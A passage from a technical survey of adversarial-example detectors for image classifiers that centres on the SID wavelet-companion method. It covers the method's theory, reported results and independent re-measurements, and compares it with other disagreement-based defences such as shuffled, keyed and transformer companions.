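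Pr{ ‖F(x̂) − G(x̂)‖² ≥ t + δ } ≥ minₖ Q½( |Cₖ(½I − ηΣ⁻¹)μₖ| , √((t + δ)/(CₖΣₖCₖᵀ)) )

where Cₖ = μₖᵀ( Σ⁻¹ − Hᵀ(HΣHᵀ)⁻¹H )

Σ is the covariance of the whole data set, and η is the size of the attack. Q½(u, v), a case of the Marcum Q-function, is the chance that a standard normal variable shifted by u has an absolute value of at least v.

The bound can be derived in three steps. F, the standard affine classifier for Gaussian classes, has logits μₖᵀΣ⁻¹x − ½μₖᵀΣ⁻¹μₖ, and G's are the same with Hx, Hμₖ and HΣHᵀ in place of x, μₖ and Σ. The two logits differ by Cₖ(x − ½μₖ), so Cₖ measures how much of the class evidence H discards. If the attack moves x by −ηΣ⁻¹μₖ, the direction that lowers F's logit for class k fastest, the difference is Gaussian with mean Cₖ(½I − ηΣ⁻¹)μₖ and variance CₖΣₖCₖᵀ. This derivation also divides the first argument of Q½ by the standard deviation, which the printed formula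 omits.

An invertible H makes the bound vacuous. In that case

Hᵀ(HΣHᵀ)⁻¹H = Hᵀ(Hᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹H⁻¹H = Σ⁻¹

so Cₖ = 0. The second argument of Q½ goes to infinity and the bound falls to zero. Nothing has gone wrong in the proof: an affine classifier can undo an invertible transform exactly, so F and G are the same function and never disagree. Tian and colleagues take this as showing that the transform must reduce the dimension. For deep networks the conclusion is weaker, because two separately trained networks usually differ somewhat even on identical inputs.

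A two-pixel example shows what the theorem covers. Let Σ and Σₖ be the identity matrix, let class k have mean (2, 1), and let H keep only the first pixel. F's logit for the class is 2x₁ + x₂ − 2.5 and G's is 2x₁ − 2, so the difference is x₂ − 0.5, which averages 0.5 on natural inputs. The attack subtracts η times (2, 1), which changes the average to 0.5 − η. The magnitude of this average falls to zero at η = 0.5 and exceeds its natural value only when η is above 1. Tian and colleagues remark that a larger η gives a larger bound, which is true in this example only when η is above 0.5.

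The example also shows how an adaptive attacker can evade the defence. Lowering x₁ alone reduces both logits equally, so their difference does not change. In general, for any vector s, the perturbation r = ΣHᵀs changes F and G by the same amounts. The theorem does not exclude such attacks because its formula only covers attacks in the direction given by F's own weights.

Theorem 2 replaces the affine classifiers with quadratic ones, which have curved boundaries:

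Pr{ ‖F(x̂) − G(x̂)‖² ≥ t + δ } ≥ minₖ { 1 − P(√(δ + t); λₖ) + P(−√(δ + t); λₖ) }

The λₖ are the nonzero eigenvalues of Σ̂ₖ^½ ( Σₖ⁻¹ − Hᵀ(HΣₖHᵀ)⁻¹H ) Σ̂ₖ^½, where Σ̂ₖ is the covariance of the attacked inputs. P(u; λₖ) is the probability that a sum of squared standard normal variables, weighted by these eigenvalues, is at most u. There is one nonzero eigenvalue for each dimension that H discards, so if H is invertible there are none and the bound is again zero. If Σₖ is the identity, an attack of size η raises every eigenvalue from 1 to (1 + η)², or to 2.25 when η is 0.5. Here a larger attack always increases the disagreement, provided it follows the direction that F's gradient gives.

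To evaluate the affine bound numerically, Tian and colleagues simulated ten Gaussian classes in 256 dimensions, with 100 examples per class and η = 0.5. The bound stayed above 0.95 up to t = 0.6δ, and they conclude that G precisely approximates the solution of the min-max problem with ξ = 1.6δ. But the min-max constraint applies to every adversarial example, and a probability of 0.95 would allow about 50 of the 1,000 to violate it.

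These results do not carry over directly to deep networks, because photographs of cats do not form a Gaussian cloud around an average cat, and a network's logits are neither affine nor quadratic in the pixels. Theorem 1 also proves that F and G disagree where the curvature premise cannot apply, since an affine classifier has a flat boundary. In both theorems, the disagreement comes from the dimensions that H discards. For deep networks, Tian and colleagues rely instead on the VGG experiment and the measured accuracy of the detector they train on the two classifiers' outputs.

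## From disagreement to a verdict: the detector and its measured accuracy

The theorems describe when F and G are likely to disagree, but a defence also needs a rule for deciding which disagreements indicate an attack. SID learns this rule from examples. For each input, it subtracts G's logits from F's, class by class, to get S(x) = F(x) − G(x).

On CIFAR-10, S(x) is a list of ten numbers. The detector, D, is a network of two fully connected layers that takes only S(x) as input, without the image or the labels that F and G predict.

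A simpler detector would flag any input for which S(x) is long. These invented logits for cat, dog and truck show how that can fail:

| Input | F | G | S(x) | Squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 4.0, 1.5, 0.0 | 3.6, 1.7, 0.1 | 0.4, −0.2, −0.1 | 0.21 |
| Natural cat that G mistakes for a dog | 2.2, 1.5, 0.1 | 1.4, 2.0, 0.2 | 0.8, −0.5, −0.1 | 0.90 |
| Cat after a strong attack | 1.0, 9.0, 0.5 | 3.0, 1.5, 0.2 | −2.0, 7.5, 0.3 | 60.3 |
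| Cat after a minimal attack | 2.0, 2.1, 0.1 | 2.4, 1.6, 0.1 | −0.4, 0.5, 0.0 | 0.41 |

A threshold of 10 catches the strong attack. The minimal attack stops as soon as F ranks "dog" first, and its S(x) is shorter than the S(x) of the natural picture that G misclassifies. Any threshold low enough to catch the minimal attack would also reject that picture. The signs do not help much, because a natural dog that G misclassifies as a cat would have the same signs as the minimal attack. D therefore has to learn finer patterns in the ten numbers.

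### How the detector learns

D's training begins once F and G are fixed. The algorithm of Tian and colleagues takes a batch of natural images that F classifies correctly and does the following:

1. It attacks F with a chosen method, such as BIM, to make an attacked copy of each image.
2. It adds random noise of the same magnitude as the attack to make a noisy copy of each image.
3. It sorts the clean and noisy images by whether F and G give them the same label.
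4. It computes S(x) for every image and adjusts D to lower the average cross-entropy over three classes: attacked (0), not attacked with matching labels (1), and not attacked with different labels (2).

The noisy copies keep D from treating every altered image as an attack. A camera sensor also changes pixels slightly, but those changes are not designed to fool F. In *Adversarial Detection with a Dynamically Stable System*, Long, Lin and Yang (2024) likewise use clean, noisy and attacked images for a detector that repeatedly damages and repairs its input. They expect noisy images to stay stable under this treatment, as clean ones do, and attacked images to drift.

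The third class, class 2, contains clean images on which F and G disagree. F is right about every clean image in the batch, so a clean image enters this class only if G is wrong about it. Its S(x) may look more like an attacked image's than an ordinary clean image's, as in the second row of the table. With only two classes, the "natural" label would have to cover both kinds of clean image. The separate class trains D to distinguish natural disagreement from disagreement under attack. Tian and colleagues introduce it to improve discrimination, but their main experiments do not compare the three-class detector with a two-class one.

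At test time, classes 1 and 2 both count as natural, and D reports an attack only if class 0 has the highest probability. D doesn't add the probabilities of the two natural classes, so it reports an attack if it gives 0.40 to class 0, 0.35 to class 1 and 0.25 to class 2, even though the natural classes total 0.60.

The algorithm never gives D a clean image that F misclassifies. G may classify such an image correctly, and a successful attack also leaves F wrong and G right. D may therefore flag many of these images as adversarial. Tests that use only correctly classified images don't count these false positives, though rejecting an image that F mislabels usually does little harm.

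Training D requires adversarial examples, although training G does not. In *Selective and Features based Adversarial Example Detection*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) call detectors trained on attacks supervised, and see their dependence on known attacks as their main limitation. *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks* (2022) warns that testing such a detector on the attack it trained on gives a "false sense of security". In one of the paper's experiments, local intrinsic dimensionality, a rival of SID, had an AUC of 83.5% when it was trained on the attack used for testing and 77.6% when it was not.

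### The original results

Tian and colleagues tested SID with ResNet34 and VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They compared it with three earlier detectors:

- Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's internal activations lie from those typical of each class, allowing for the spread of the data.
- Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) looks at how the distances from an input to its neighbours are distributed.
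- Feature squeezing compares F's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy that has fewer colours or less detail. It does not train on attacks.

The AUC scores on CIFAR-10, in per cent, come from detectors that faced the same attack in training and testing, apart from feature squeezing:

| Network and attack | SID | Mahalanobis | LID | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34, DeepFool | 97.08 | 93.72 | 93.49 | 84.63 |
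| ResNet34, FGSM | 94.79 | 99.89 | 96.54 | 78.66 |
| ResNet34, BIM | 99.38 | 92.73 | 80.52 | 89.06 |
| ResNet34, C&W | 96.56 | 94.22 | 81.21 | 85.51 |
| VGG19, DeepFool | 98.32 | 93.84 | 90.02 | 90.78 |
| VGG19, FGSM | 84.92 | 99.76 | 96.85 | 78.28 |
| VGG19, BIM | 96.55 | 89.13 | 80.04 | 79.94 |
| VGG19, C&W | 95.61 | 78.84 | 73.68 | 76.34 |

The pattern on SVHN is the same. Across both datasets, SID has the best score in all twelve tests with DeepFool, BIM or C&W, and it comes third in all four with FGSM. Its worst result is 84.92% on FGSM against VGG19, where Mahalanobis distance reaches 99.76%.

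SID does worst on FGSM, even though FGSM is the crudest of the four attacks. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbation. For ResNet34 on SVHN, SID was the best detector of FGSM up to a perturbation magnitude of 0.41, but fell behind Mahalanobis distance and LID above that. Beyond 3.68, all the detectors were almost perfect. If these magnitudes are Euclidean lengths with colour values between 0 and 1, they correspond to FGSM steps of about 2/255 and 17/255. Tian and colleagues argue that a large FGSM perturbation hardly counts as a successful attack, and that the main challenge is to detect small ones. SID was the best detector of small perturbations in every case they tested.

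These attacks are all oblivious. Tian and colleagues also reported high scores against an attacker who knows the defence, but Bryniarski and colleagues later overturned that result.

### Attacks that the detector has not seen

Tian and colleagues also trained D on one attack and tested it on the other three. With ResNet34 on CIFAR-10, the twelve scores averaged 94.6%, compared with 96.7% when D was trained and tested on the same attack. The lowest score was 90.31%, when D was trained on FGSM and tested on BIM. Over both datasets, SID scored higher than Mahalanobis distance and LID in 23 of 24 cross-attack tests.

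Their explanation is that sophisticated attacks all approximate the smallest perturbation that works, so they end in the same curved regions of F's boundary. A less specific explanation would also fit. All four attacks follow F's gradients and do not use G, so they may have similar effects on F − G wherever the boundary bends.

SID scored higher than the other detectors, but its accuracy did not drop less when the attack changed. On CIFAR-10, Mahalanobis distance averaged 89.2% on the attack it trained on and 88.1% on the others, a smaller drop than SID's. These figures also conflict with those from the first experiment. When trained and tested on FGSM against ResNet34, Mahalanobis distance scored 99.89% in the first experiment but 83.21% in the second, although the test is described the same way in both. LID fell from 96.54% to 76.54%, while SID changed by about one point. The main text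 doesn't explain the difference, so part of SID's lead on unseen attacks may come from unusually low scores for the other detectors.

### The 2025 re-measurement

Han and colleagues retested SID as a baseline for their own detector, using Tian and colleagues' released code. They applied ten attack settings to every CIFAR-10 test image that VGG19 classified correctly. For each setting, they used 60% of the adversarial examples to train D, 10% to validate it and 30% to test it.

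Their list includes three attacks that do not need F's gradients. Square alters square patches and uses only F's scores, while Triangle Attack uses only F's labels. VNI-FGSM computes its perturbations on another network, here VGG13, and relies on transfer. For C&W, κ sets how far the wrong class must lead. In the table, "success" is the share of attacks that fool F, and the other columns give SID's AUC, all in per cent:

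| Attack | Success, ordinary F | SID, same model | SID, trained on VGG16 | Success, robust F | SID, robust F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 1/255 | 38.21 | 68.09 | 67.83 | 4.92 | 63.15 |
| PGD, 8/255 | 100.00 | 99.35 | 92.84 | 45.37 | 75.69 |
| AutoAttack, 1/255 | 46.31 | 72.23 | 70.59 | 6.36 | 51.67 |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 100.00 | 99.23 | 90.52 | 50.51 | 76.25 |
| C&W, κ = 0 | 100.00 | 85.54 | 79.29 | 62.37 | 90.10 |
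| C&W, κ = 1 | 100.00 | 86.21 | 79.30 | 77.92 | 89.27 |
| DeepFool | 100.00 | 86.83 | 83.14 | 100.00 | 92.28 |
| Square, 8/255 | 99.87 | 94.98 | 89.31 | 44.68 | 80.80 |
| Triangle Attack | 99.80 | 97.65 | 95.36 | 99.73 | 93.52 |
| VNI-FGSM, 8/255 | 89.35 | 85.65 | 73.03 | 3.48 | 62.88 |
| Average AUC | | 87.58 | 82.12 | | 77.56 |

With an ordinary F and a detector trained on the same attack against the same model, SID averages 87.58%. It is nearly perfect against PGD at 8/255, but at 1/255 it scores an attacked image above a natural one only about two times in three. VNI-FGSM is harder to detect than PGD at the same perturbation budget. An attacked image that transfers from VGG13 to VGG19 may well fool G too, since G is also a VGG19, with a wavelet layer in front.

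The average falls to 82.12% when Han and colleagues build SID around VGG16 and test it on attacks against VGG19. This test is more realistic for a defender who cannot generate attacks against the protected model.

With an adversarially trained F, SID averages 77.56%, even though D again trains on the same attack and model. Han and colleagues give two reasons for the decline, which they saw across the detectors they compared. A robust classifier is less overconfident, so its outputs differ less between natural and attacked images. Fewer attacks also succeed, which leaves D with too few training examples. The robust VGG19 correctly classifies 7,419 test images (74.19%), and VNI-FGSM fools it on 3.48% of those. That gives about 258 adversarial examples, and 60% of them is about 155.

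A shortage of adversarial examples for training cannot fully explain the drops in AUC. PGD at 8/255 still leaves about 2,000 examples, yet the AUC falls from 99.35% to 75.69%. The drops are also concentrated among attacks with a fixed perturbation budget. DeepFool and C&W, which enlarge the perturbation until it works, become easier to detect when F is robust, probably because they have to change the image more.

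### What could explain the gap

Tian and colleagues' four scores for VGG19 on CIFAR-10 average 93.9%, about six points more than Han and colleagues' 87.58%. Part of the gap comes from the choice of attacks. Without PGD and AutoAttack at 1/255, Han and colleagues' average would be 91.9%.

The two papers still report different scores for SID on attacks they share. Tian and colleagues report 98.32% on DeepFool and 95.61% on C&W, while Han and colleagues report 86.83% and about 86%. But Han and colleagues report a higher score on PGD at 8/255, 99.35%, than the 96.55% Tian and colleagues report on BIM, a closely related attack, so a weaker version of SID does not by itself explain the differences.

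Perturbation size is a plausible cause, given how much it matters in the re-measurement. Han and colleagues used mild settings. Their DeepFool steps only 2% further than it needs to cross the boundary, and their C&W requires a lead (κ) of 0 or 1. Tian and colleagues report their perturbation sizes in a supplement. Han and colleagues found that feature squeezing detected C&W less well at the higher κ, with an AUC of 89.47% instead of 93.58%. In Tian and colleagues' test, it scored only 76.34%. If Tian and colleagues altered their C&W images more strongly, that could explain both the low score for feature squeezing and the high one for SID. Different settings for feature squeezing could also explain its score, and neither paper isolates the cause.

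The re-measurement undermines the claim that SID works best against small perturbations. With an ordinary F, feature squeezing beat SID on PGD and AutoAttack at 1/255, on both versions of C&W and on DeepFool. SID did better on the other five attacks, including all four with a budget of 8/255. The original comparison across perturbation sizes used ResNet34 on SVHN, so SID's advantage there may not extend to other networks and images.

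### A second independent test

In *AED-PADA*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested SID only on attacks it had not been trained on. They trained it on each of ten older attacks in turn, tested it on seven newer ones with a budget of 2/255, and averaged the results. They report accuracy, which is not comparable with AUC. With equal numbers of natural and attacked images, random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

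| Dataset | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 76.0% | 74.5% |
| SVHN | 70.5% | 68.0% |
| ImageNet | 53.9% | 48.7% |

SID's ranking also changes. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, LID reaches 84.4%, eight points more than SID, although SID had beaten it in every cross-attack test by Tian and colleagues. SID's accuracy varies widely between attacks. It is about 87% on several variants of FGSM but only 53.7% on SSA, an attack that works on an image's frequencies. Most of the other detectors also do poorly on SSA, so this result does not show a particular weakness in the wavelet companion.

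Training SID on several attacks at once made little difference to its accuracy. In tests by Peng and colleagues, accuracy rose only from 76.0% to 76.7% with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and fell from 68.0% to 64.6% with VGG-16 on SVHN. The mixed training set contained fewer images, which may have offset some of the benefit of more varied training.

Larger perturbations were not always easier for SID to detect. After training at 2/255 with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, its accuracy rose from 55.2% at 1/255 to 68.0% at 4/255, then fell to 64.6% at 8/255. Han and colleagues found nearly perfect detection at 8/255, but they had trained D on attacks of that size. D seems to learn what S(x) looks like after a particular kind of attack, rather than a general rule that an attack is more likely when disagreement is greater. Stronger attacks may also transfer better to G, which would reduce the disagreement.

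SID transfers well between networks. A detector trained on attacks against ResNet-18 scored 74.2% on attacks against VGG-16, almost the same as one trained on attacks against VGG-16 itself. S(x) has one entry per class whatever the architecture, so the same D fits both. Mahalanobis distance and LID use F's internal layers, whose sizes differ between architectures, and Peng and colleagues could not transfer either method at all. SID also lost less than three points when transferred between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which both have ten classes.

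On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, SID performed about as well as guessing. Peng and colleagues do not report how accurately the companion classified those images, so it is unclear whether G or D caused the poor result.

### The cost of a second model

SID needs fairly little time and memory to run. Using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Peng and colleagues measured 2.16 milliseconds per image and 1,592 megabytes of graphics memory. LID took 8.13 milliseconds and Mahalanobis distance 18.05, and each needed more than 7,000 megabytes. Because G has nearly the same architecture as F and D adds very little computation, the defence requires roughly twice the computation of F alone.

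Training takes more computation because the defender has to train a second full-size network and then attack every image in D's training set. A ten-step attack needs ten gradient computations per image, and the algorithm as written repeats the attack in every pass through the data. Han and colleagues left SID out of their ImageNet experiments because training the wavelet companion there would have taken too much computation.

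## Other ways of making the second classifier differ

SID's second classifier has nearly the same architecture as F and is trained on the same photographs, so most of the difference between them has to come from the wavelet transform. Other designers have changed the training loss, the architecture, the arrangement of the pixels or the task. Unless stated otherwise, the results below are for oblivious attacks. They come from different test images and attack settings, so small differences between them mean little.

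### Training networks to disagree

Tian and colleagues decided against training G to disagree with F on attacked images because they expected it to overfit. Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart (2017), in *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples*, had already tried a related method that uses random noise instead of attacks. They train N networks together to minimise

J = −(1/N) Σₙ ln σₙ,ᵧ(x) + λ · A(x̃)

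where A(x̃) is the average of σₙ(x̃) · σₘ(x̃) over all pairs of networks n and m

σₙ(x) is the list of probabilities that network n gives for image x, and σₙ,ᵧ(x) is its probability for the correct class y. The first term is therefore the usual cross-entropy. The second is a penalty on agreement, with weight λ, and it applies to x̃, a copy of x in which every value has moved by a random amount between −η and η. The dot product measures agreement. If two networks both give cat, dog and truck probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the product is 0.82. If one of them swaps cat and dog, it falls to 0.18.

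The penalty for agreeing applies whether the networks are right or wrong, so the loss rises even when both correctly recognise a slightly noisy cat. On CIFAR-10, η is 0.03, or about 8/255. The networks have to label an image correctly but disagree about a copy that looks the same, so the difference between their outputs has to change sharply over a very small change in the image.

Bagnall and colleagues use a rank vote to detect attacks. Each network ranks the classes, with 0 for the most likely, 1 for the next and so on. The system adds up the ranks for each class and takes the smallest total as its disagreement score. If five networks give "cat" ranks of 0, 0, 1, 0 and 2, its total is 3. On CIFAR-10, the system rejects an image when this score is above 5. Otherwise it adds up the networks' probabilities for each class and returns the class with the largest sum.

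This ensemble flagged 4.6% of natural CIFAR-10 images, but 39.2% of images with harmless random noise of up to 0.02 per value, so a slightly grainy camera could cause many false alarms. The ensemble caught only 6.4% of oblivious C&W attacks, barely more than its false positive rate on natural images. About 47% of those attacks both fooled the ensemble and passed the detector. The paper's headline detection rate of 68.1% is for a C&W attack on the ensemble itself, whose perturbation vectors were about 1.8 times as long as those of the oblivious attacks.

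Noise is probably a poor substitute for an attack. Random changes mostly cancel out in a network's scores, while an attack concentrates on the directions that most affect them, so two networks can learn to disagree on noisy images without disagreeing on attacked ones. Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, targeted those directions explicitly by training 16 pairs of LeNet networks on MNIST. The loss pushed the two networks' gradients with respect to the image to be parallel in eight pairs and perpendicular in the other eight. The median transfer rate of an iterative attack was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones.

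The angle between the two classifiers' gradients explains the gap. If an attacker takes a small step r along F's gradient, G's output changes by roughly the product of the length of G's gradient, the length of r and the cosine of the angle between the gradients. At a right angle, the cosine is zero and the step doesn't change G's output. This holds only for small steps, because both gradients turn as the image moves. Adam and colleagues suggest building a detector from such a pair, but they did not build one, and they leave open how much the extra training goal would reduce accuracy on harder images than digits.

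### Pairing two existing architectures

Two networks with different architectures may disagree under attack without any special training. *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch* (Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2018) pairs VGG16 with ResNet50, two convolutional networks trained separately in the ordinary way, on CIFAR-10. For each input, the system joins the ten probabilities from each network into one list of 20. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest gap it can, then uses this list to classify the input as natural or attacked.

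The SVM needs attacked examples for training, so Monteiro and colleagues take 10,000 images and attack about half of them, choosing one of the two networks at random as the target each time. They enlarge each perturbation only until the target misclassifies the image. The SVM's accuracy was 93% for FGSM, BIM and JSMA (an attack that changes a few influential pixels) and 91% for DeepFool. When they trained it on one of these attacks and tested it on another, accuracy was between 89% and 93%.

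These results seem to conflict with Han and colleagues' observation that attacks that fooled VGG19 also fooled an ordinary ResNet34. Attack strength probably accounts for much of the difference. Monteiro and colleagues used attacks that stop at the first network's decision boundary, usually before the image reaches the second network's. Han and colleagues used PGD with a budget of 8/255, which can push an image well past both.

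The SVM may also detect some adversarial examples without comparing the two models. An attack that stops at the decision boundary leaves the target network assigning almost equal probabilities to two classes. The SVM receives those probabilities, so it could recognise the near-tie from them alone. A test with only one network's outputs would show whether it does, but Monteiro and colleagues do not report one.

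False alarms may also be more common in practice than in these tests. The natural images came from the set used to train both networks, and the networks probably agree more often on those images than on new ones. Each network mislabels about 8% of new CIFAR-10 images.

### Shuffling the image

*Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (Alam, Datta and colleagues, 2022) uses the same architecture for both classifiers but rearranges the second one's input. Its split-and-shuffle method cuts each image into four or nine blocks and puts them in a random order, chosen once and used for every image. A second VGG-16 learns to classify the shuffled images, in which a cat's ears and paws are still present but not in their usual places. The detector flags any input that the two networks label differently.

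Shuffling an image's blocks discards no information, unlike SID's weighted sum of sub-bands, so any disagreement between the two classifiers must come from how the second one learns. A convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels through small filters. Moving the blocks changes which parts of the image are neighbours, so the network has to rely on different combinations of features.

Alam and colleagues' formal argument for the method uses linear classifiers. But plain shuffling is invertible, so linear versions of F and G would never disagree, for the same reason as in Tian and colleagues' first theorem.

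The shuffled companion is less accurate than F. On CIFAR-10, F's accuracy was 92.0%, while the companion's was 84.9% with four blocks and 77.7% with nine. Letting the blocks overlap, so that strips of the picture appear twice, raised these figures to 89.5% and 86.6%. Alam and colleagues used the overlapping version to test detection:

| Blocks | Attacks detected | Natural images flagged |
|---|---|---|
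| Four | 63–71% for BIM, PGD and C&W; 72% for FGSM | 17–24% |
| Nine | 75–79% | 26–31% |

With more blocks, the companion differs more, so the pair catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. Two classifiers can give different labels only if at least one is wrong, so the four-block pair, with error rates of 8.0% and 10.5%, can disagree on at most 18.5% of the test images. Three of its four reported false positive rates exceed that limit. The rates also vary with the attack, although the natural images do not depend on it. The paper does not explain either point.

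Shuffling usually worked better than using a companion that differs from F only in its random starting weights. Alam and colleagues counted an attack as successful if both networks gave the same wrong label. On CIFAR-10, shuffling with nine blocks lowered the success rate from 63.7% to 31.9% for C&W and from 37.8% to 27.8% for PGD, but raised it from 14.4% to 19.1% for FGSM.

They also tried constraining the companion's parameters to make it differ from F. They identified the parameters that mattered most in F's last two layers and held the corresponding ones in G at zero during training. This companion's accuracy was 88.2%, close to the 89.5% of the F it was paired with, but it caught only 64–68% of attacks and flagged 28–31% of natural images.

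Retraining the companion makes a drastic change like shuffling possible. Feature squeezing and similar detectors instead run F itself on the altered copy, so the change must be mild enough for F to still classify it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, tested mild changes such as blurring, rotation and added noise. They found that no single transformation detects every kind of attack, so they trained a network to combine the scores from nine transformations.

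### What a secret key adds

A shuffled companion can also keep its arrangement secret. Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues, in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, do this with individual colour values:

1. They divide the image into square blocks of M × M pixels.
2. They write each block as a list of its colour values.
3. They reorder every list in the same way, as a secret key K prescribes.
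4. They put the blocks back together, and G learns to classify the result.

A block of 4 × 4 pixels in three colours has 48 values, which can be ordered in about 10⁶¹ ways. The detector is a small classifier that receives the logits of F and G together and learns from 8,000 natural and 8,000 attacked images.

Both F and G are ResNet-18 networks. On natural CIFAR-10 images, F's accuracy was 95.2% and G's was 91.6%. On images altered by PGD, F's accuracy fell to 10.0% and G's to 88.2%. The detector's AUC was 100.0% for PGD, 95.2% for C&W and 95.2% for JSMA, compared with 98.3%, 72.7% and 92.1% for Mahalanobis distance.

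FGSM was the exception, with an AUC of 80.5% against 99.4% for Mahalanobis distance. Osakabe and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of the attack. F still classified 55.7% of the FGSM images correctly, and the test apparently counts these images as attacked even though the attack failed. F and G are likely to agree on them, so a detector based on disagreement will miss them. These misses are mostly harmless because F's label is right.

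Secrecy prevents an attacker from computing G's gradients. To target the companion, the attacker has to build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* tested this on 60 networks that distinguish real faces from manipulated ones. It excluded any substitute that shared the target's architecture or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. On average, at least one of the remaining substitutes produced an attack that fooled the target for 64.48% of images. This is an upper limit, since a real attacker would have to try many versions of an image on the target to find the one that works. But it shows that hiding a model's details is weak protection against someone who can keep trying.

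If the key leaks, the attacker can train a much closer substitute on images shuffled in the same way. If G's weights leak too, the attacker can compute G's gradients exactly by shuffling the image, calculating the gradient and moving each value back to its original position. Alam and colleagues use this reversal when they test their defence against an informed attacker. The shuffling may still have made G's features different from F's, but it no longer hides anything. Replacing a leaked key requires retraining G from scratch on the new arrangement, then retraining the detector on G's new outputs. Osakabe and colleagues do not report a test with a leaked key.

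### Asking the companion about F's label

The Prediction Inconsistency Detector (PID) of Han and colleagues uses a different kind of network as the companion and a very simple score:

score = 1 − g_y(x)

where g_y(x) is the probability that G gives to F's label y. The designer can set the threshold from natural images alone, so PID needs no adversarial examples, and it uses nothing from F except its label.

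Adam and colleagues had used a similar score. Their companion was a triplet network, which learns to place images of the same class close together, and they flagged an image if the two models' probabilities for F's label differed by at least 0.4. Among the FGSM images made against their primary classifier, 1,060 also fooled the triplet network, but the detector missed only 70. In most of the other cases, the two models made different errors, which is enough to reveal the attack. The two models gave the same label to 91% of natural digits.

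PID ignores F's confidence, and this matters when F is adversarially trained, because such classifiers are less confident on all images. These invented outputs show the effect:

| Input | F: cat, dog, truck | G: cat, dog, truck | Sum of differences | PID score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural cat | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Attacked cat | 0.38, 0.42, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

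The sum of differences is higher for the natural picture, because F is unsure of a label that G is sure of. PID's score separates the two inputs easily. In Han and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with an ordinary F, the average AUC was 98.96% for the sum and 99.29% for PID. With a robust F, the average AUC fell to 78.94% for the sum but was 99.30% for PID.

Han and colleagues compared three kinds of companion. The first row of the table is a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to each other. CLIP is a model that learned to match pictures with captions and can classify CIFAR-10 images without further training. F is VGG19 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet50 on ImageNet, and the figures are average AUCs over ten attack settings, in per cent:

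| Companion | CIFAR-10, ordinary F | CIFAR-10, robust F | ImageNet, ordinary F | ImageNet, robust F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 99.29 | 99.30 | 98.31 | 96.81 |
| CLIP | 98.36 | 98.37 | 95.34 | 94.28 |
| Adversarially trained convolutional network | 95.14 | 92.75 | 96.93 | 95.06 |

SID averaged 87.58% on the same CIFAR-10 attacks with an ordinary F, even though its detector had trained on each of them. PID's lowest CIFAR-10 scores were 97.02% with an ordinary F and 94.90% with a robust one, both against VNI-FGSM, the attack designed to transfer.

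The table doesn't include an ordinary ResNet34, which would have been a poor companion for an ordinary VGG19 because PGD fooled both. But when Han and colleagues attacked the robust VGG19, the same ResNet34 gave the false label a low probability. Whether a companion is suitable therefore depends on F as well as on G. The adversarially trained companion's performance on CIFAR-10 also depended on F, and was worse when F was robust too.

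The transformer also has the advantage of higher accuracy, 98.35% on CIFAR-10 compared with 92.21% for VGG19. A second classifier that is nearly always right will disagree with F's label whenever F is wrong, whether or not anyone has attacked the image. As with SID, the tests leave out natural images that F misclassifies, here 7.79% of them, so they do not count these alarms. A defender with enough compute to run the transformer on every input might also reasonably question why F should make the decision. But the second classifier doesn't have to be more accurate than F for the method to work. The adversarially trained ResNet34 was less accurate than VGG19, with only 83.44% of CIFAR-10 test images correct, and still reached an average AUC of 95.14%.

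### Which similarities let attacks through

Han and colleagues credit the transformer's success to its accuracy and its unusual architecture. The deepfake study makes it possible to examine the second explanation, because its 60 networks combine six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Its comparisons change one of these features at a time. The table gives the increase in the transfer rate, in percentage points, when the attacked model and the target share a feature. The second attack is a version of C&W that also has to work after small rotations, shifts and added noise:

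| Shared feature | AutoAttack | C&W variant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

The family effect, which excludes pairs with exactly the same architecture, is small, so choosing a transformer for its architecture alone may help less than Han and colleagues suggest. Their CIFAR-10 companion was also pretrained on ImageNet, whereas VGG19 was trained only on CIFAR-10. The large effect of pretraining in the deepfake study suggests that this difference contributed to PID's result.

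By the same measure, Monteiro and colleagues' two networks differ only in exact architecture, since both train from scratch on the same images. That difference should help more against attacks like AutoAttack than against the C&W variant. The companion classifiers used by Alam and colleagues and by Osakabe and colleagues share F's architecture and training images, so their defences depend entirely on the shuffling.

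The deepfake networks have only two possible labels, so an attack that fools both models makes them agree on the wrong answer. With ten or a thousand classes, two fooled models may output different wrong labels, which would reveal the attack. The percentages therefore don't measure how often attacks would evade a CIFAR-10 detector, though the ranking of the features may still apply.

### Comparing two tasks

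Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, found that a companion with the same architecture as F is a good choice when the two models perform different tasks. This is unexpected if similarity lets attacks through. In their system for driving scenes, one model draws a labelled box around each object, and the other also marks the exact pixels that the object covers (instance segmentation).

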